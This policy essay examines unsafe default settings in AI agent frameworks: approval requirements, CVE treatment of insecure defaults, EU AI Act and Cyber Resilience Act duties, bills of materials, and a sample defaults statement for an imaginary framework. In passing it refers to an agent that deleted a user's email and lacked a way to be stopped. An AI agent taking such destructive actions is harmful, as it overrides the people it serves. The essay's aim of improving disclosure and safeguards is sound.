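Courts do not yet have a standard safety test for agents, so integrators and operators depend largely on what maintainers tell them about a framework's defaults. Most of that information is in documentation that operators seldom read. Several laws and standards projects are meant to improve disclosure, but few deal directly with default settings.

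### What maintainers tell builders now

Microsoft is unusually frank in its documentation for Agent Framework, its successor to AutoGen. It calls secure agents a "shared responsibility" and makes developers responsible for checking inputs, securing data and configuring tools. It also discloses the most important default, which is that an agent may use every tool the developer supplies without asking the user. The developer has to add approval for risky actions such as deleting data or sending email.

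The framework doesn't limit message length or request rate, because Microsoft doesn't know what is reasonable for each application. That is a good reason to leave out a rate limit, since a clinic and a bank need different ones, but it would be a weaker reason to leave out approval. Microsoft can't know whether a developer's function reads a calendar or wipes it, but the developer does. The framework could refuse to load a tool until the developer had marked whether it needs approval. This would take a few seconds per tool and leave no default to overlook.

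The notice does much to meet Microsoft's duty to disclose, at least towards developers. It doesn't protect anyone until a developer acts on it, and the password experiments suggest that many won't. It also doesn't reach people further down the chain. The clinic's receptionist won't read Microsoft's developer pages, and a patient has no reason to know they exist. The notice would therefore help Microsoft more in a dispute with an integrator than in a claim by an injured patient.

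Products built on frameworks often come with less information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 widely used agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. The gaps were largest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat products. Only nine of the 30 agents had a documented sandbox. Four autonomous agents lacked a documented way to stop them, the control that Summer Yue needed.

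Makers of consumer agents typically described built-in protections, while platforms for building agents tended to let customers choose whether to use them. Staufer and colleagues excluded development frameworks. They also tested nothing themselves, so a product with a blank entry may still have a good safeguard, but an integrator choosing a platform lacks the same information. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

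### How flaw lists treat unsafe defaults

Operators who never read the documentation may still run a scanner that checks their software against the list of CVEs. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide what goes on that list. The CNA for a piece of software is often its maker, and GitHub is the CNA for many open-source projects.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, advise CNAs to treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially if the defaults allow a direct attack or would surprise users. PraisonAI's open server allowed a direct attack and received a CVE. CrewAI's silent fallback would have surprised most users. But a CNA may exclude defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". This exception could cover Qdrant's missing login, which its documentation warns about.

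Without the exception, every database with a documented open mode could stay on the list permanently, and scanners would raise alarms about servers on safe private networks. But the exception also makes operators who rely on the list less likely to learn about a dangerous default if its maintainer has documented it thoroughly.

CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* links 567 flaws to the category for insecure initial settings, a tiny share of the hundreds of thousands of CVEs. Many unsafe defaults are probably filed elsewhere, for example under missing logins. CIRCL's *CWE 1188* lists a clear example from Misskey, a social media platform. Its developers added a setting to stop attackers from bypassing a limit on login attempts, but shipped it with the unsafe value. The flaw received a CVE, and the fix was to change the default to `false`.

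GCVE's *CWE-1327 Binding to an Unrestricted IP Address* includes a case closer to agents. 9router, which passes requests to AI models, listened on every network by default while its command-line tool displayed "localhost". That display would have misled an operator who checked it, so no documentation exception should apply. The entry also involves a coding error in how 9router recognised local requests.

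Maintainers and researchers often disagree about whether a default is a flaw. If the matter is already public, the maker's CNA has 72 hours to respond. If the CNA declines or doesn't answer, a supervising organisation called a Root decides, and can direct another CNA to issue the CVE. If the matter isn't public and the CNA finds no vulnerability, the reporter has to open a formal dispute. When a CNA can't reach a clear decision, the CVE Program advises it to issue a CVE, which can carry a "disputed" label.

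Marking a CVE entry as disputed can keep users from learning about the vulnerability. Ray, an open-source framework for running AI workloads on many machines, let anyone who could reach its control interface submit jobs without logging in. Its maker, Anyscale, argued that this was intended because Ray belonged on a protected network, and the CVE was marked as disputed. In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the open interface for seven months. Some vulnerability scanners had left out the disputed entry, so they didn't warn their users.

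The rules also help explain why OX Security's work on MCP produced many CVEs for individual products. If there is a safe way to use a shared function, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own CVE. The problem gets a single CVE only if no safe way exists. A developer can use MCP's launcher safely by setting the command in advance, so the current rules favour separate entries. Operators of a product that nobody has examined will find no entry for it, even if it uses the launcher in the same unsafe way.

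Publishing a flaw also alerts attackers. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, which leaves maintainers less time to release a fix. This risk is a weaker reason for not disclosing an unsafe default, because attackers may need no special technique to exploit it and operators can often change the setting before a fix is released.

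Scanners mostly compare version numbers, so a clean scan is poor evidence that an agent's settings are safe. If an operator upgraded Misskey but kept a saved copy of the unsafe setting, a scanner could report the problem as fixed. An operator who corrected the setting by hand on the old version could get a false alarm.

### What Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires

Article 25(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a company that provides a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with the suppliers of its tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give the company so that it can comply with the Act. For a commercial orchestration library, the information could reasonably include a list of defaults, although the paragraph doesn't mention them.

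Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this among the Act's four open-source exemptions. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89*, the Act should only encourage these developers to adopt common documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets. These formats were designed mainly for models and datasets, so a maintainer could follow this advice and still not mention that the framework's control panel has no login.

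It is less clear whether a company that gives away a library to sell services around it can use the exemption. Paragraph 4 depends on the licence, but another recital in the Act says that components monetised through technical support or a related platform shouldn't benefit from the open-source exceptions. The Commission's view under the Cyber Resilience Act is less strict, because selling support separately doesn't make free software commercial. The same library could therefore be exempt under one law and not the other.

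The duty also won't take effect for some time. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only books physiotherapy appointments probably isn't high-risk, and neither was the agent that deleted Yue's email. Even if the high-risk rules had applied in full in 2026, they would have done little about most incidents involving open-source agents.

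### What a bill of materials leaves out

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. It helps an integrator find out quickly whether a product contains a flawed library. The Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to prepare one that covers at least the product's direct components, though they needn't publish it. A bill that covers only direct components might list an agent framework but not the other libraries that the framework installs.

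An entry for PraisonAI in CycloneDX, one of the two main formats, could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "library",
  "name": "praisonai",
  "version": "4.6.33",
  "purl": "pkg:pypi/praisonai@4.6.33"
}
```

The last line identifies the package and where it came from. A scanner can match it to the CVE for PraisonAI's open server. But the entry doesn't show whether the integrator uses that server, whether it requires a login or which networks can reach it. If the integrator upgrades to 4.6.34 but keeps a copied configuration file that turns login off, the entry will list the new version even though the server is still open.

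AI versions of these lists add information about models and data. CycloneDX has supported model cards since 2023. SPDX, the other main format, added an AI section in 2024 with fields for training, known limitations and whether a system can act without human involvement. That last field is close to an approval setting, but its yes-or-no answer doesn't show which actions need approval. An integrator could record settings in CycloneDX's general-purpose property fields. But without agreed names for those settings, one project might write `auth: off` and another `login_required: false`, and a scanner would have trouble comparing them.

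### A one-page statement of defaults

A maintainer could fill this gap with a short statement published with each release. The following example is for an imaginary framework called Larkspur.

**Larkspur 2.3: default settings**

| Setting | Default | Exceptions | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Accepts connections only from the same computer | The Docker version listens inside its container, and its port is open only to the host computer | A proxy on the same machine can pass on requests from outside |
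| Login | Required, including for local connections; setup creates a random token | None | Anyone who copies the token can get in |
| Code execution | Runs only in a sandbox and stops if the sandbox is unavailable | The quickstart project has code execution turned off | Code in the sandbox can still read files the operator shares with it |
| Approval | Reading needs none; deleting, paying and writing to a new address do | Scheduled jobs skip these actions because nobody is there to approve them | People may approve requests without reading them |
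| Memory | Keeps notes for 90 days, labels their source and resends the user's limits with every model request | Notes from version 1 have no source label | The model may ignore a label or a limit |
| Upgrades | Saved settings stay as they are | `larkspur defaults` lists those looser than the current defaults | Operators may never run the command |

The exceptions column is there because the settings in OpenClaw and PraisonAI depended on how people installed them. The last column should stop maintainers from overstating a protection, as CrewAI did with its container. An integrator could read the page in five minutes and see, for example, that the booking product needs its own rule for cancellations.

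Larkspur's maintainers should also publish the statement as a machine-readable file. An automated test could then install each release in every supported way and block the release if its actual settings differed from the published ones. A bill of materials could link to the file, and a scanner could compare it with the settings on a live server. This would show how the operator's settings differ from those the maintainers shipped, which is often the main point in dispute after an incident.

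Publishing a statement carries some legal risk, and after the D-Link case a maintainer may feel safer publishing nothing than publishing a table with a mistake in it. A safe harbour for accurate, tested statements would remove much of that disincentive. It shouldn't cover the unsafe default itself, because a maintainer could then escape responsibility for an open server by describing it correctly.

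### What the standards projects cover

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's main standards body, launched its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) in February. The initiative covers industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on security and identity, and it produces voluntary guidelines. Booth (2026) continues the identity work in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which is more relevant to Scott Shambaugh's call for traceable agents than to default settings.

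NIST's catalogue of security controls, which federal agencies must use, includes secure defaults as a design principle. It also has a control that lets an agency require a developer to deliver a product with the agency's chosen configuration as the default. NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to single agents and groups of agents in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. (US agencies now have to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".) These overlays could matter a good deal because agencies can put such requirements in their contracts, but the only outline NIST has listed so far is for predictive AI.

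In November NIST (2026) also released a draft guide to attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December, so maintainers could still ask it to add a section on defaults. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is less relevant to maintainers because it mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

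OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, published a list for agents in December 2025. Its ten entries include misuse of tools, unexpected code execution and poisoned memory, and OWASP advises builders to give agents no more autonomy than a task needs. Defaults contribute to several of these risks but have no separate entry. By contrast, OWASP ranks security misconfiguration second on its list for web applications, and that entry includes unchanged default accounts.

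Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations that deploy agents to limit the agents' access to tools and data in advance and to require human approval at important points. It also advises them to agree with outside suppliers on who is responsible for what, which a company can do by contract when it buys a platform. A clinic that downloads a free library can't follow this advice because it has nobody to negotiate with.

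The most direct work on defaults is for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for 41 standards to support the Act, including one on secure default configurations. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the EU has formally recognised it, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The Commission set a deadline of 30 October 2027 for the standard on defaults, six weeks before the requirement takes effect, so companies will have to design their products before they can rely on the standard.

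| Project | What it covers on defaults | Main audience | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's agent initiative | Nothing specific yet | Standards bodies and developers | No |
| NIST's planned agent overlays | Could adapt existing controls on secure defaults | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Possibly, through agency rules and contracts |
| OWASP's agent list | Limited autonomy and permissions, but no separate entry | Builders and security teams | No, unless a contract refers to it |
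| Singapore's framework | Limits on access and points for approval | Organisations that deploy agents | No |
| European standard on secure defaults | The whole subject | Manufacturers | No, but it will support a binding duty |

None of these projects is aimed mainly at volunteers who write agent libraries. A general European standard will probably define secure login and network settings. It is unlikely to specify which actions an agent should ask about first, because the more specific standards the Commission requested cover products such as browsers, password managers and home assistants, not agent frameworks. Maintainers of the leading frameworks could agree on names for the settings in Larkspur's table much sooner, since they would not have to decide which values are safe.

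### Who would pay for the work

A statement like Larkspur's might take a volunteer two days to write, and keeping it accurate by hand would take far longer. If each check took ten minutes, a project with as many releases as PraisonAI, which has 600 a year, would spend 100 hours a year on them. An automated test would remove most of that work, but someone would have to build it and investigate when it fails.

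Without a shared statement of the settings, every integrator has to work them out separately. If a thousand companies each spent four hours on this, it would take 4,000 hours to produce private copies of the same page. It would make more sense for one company to write the statement and give it to the project. The maintainer would still have to review it, and volunteers often lack time for reviews.

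Public money is the simplest way to pay for such work without burdening volunteers. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency has paid for maintenance of widely used open-source software since 2022. In the United States, NIST points to a National Science Foundation programme that invests in the security of open-source ecosystems, including protocols for agents. Grants suit one-off jobs, such as building a test, better than long-term work, such as answering security reports every week for years.

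Companies can also pay voluntarily. Members of the Open Source Pledge promise at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ, so a booking company with ten developers would pay at least $20,000 across all the projects it uses. But competitors can use the same libraries and pay nothing. A compulsory levy on companies that sell agent products would solve this, but somebody would have to decide which projects deserved the money.

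Paying open-source developers according to the popularity of their software is risky. In 2025 Amazon's security researchers found more than 150,000 packages in npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, that people had created to collect rewards from tea.xyz, a scheme that pays open-source developers in cryptocurrency. A fund for agent frameworks could instead pay for finished work, such as a tested statement of defaults or a login requirement that is on by default. Its administrators could check both by installing the software.

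The money should go to volunteers and small non-profits first. A company that gives away a framework to attract paying customers can reasonably be expected to pay for writing the page itself.
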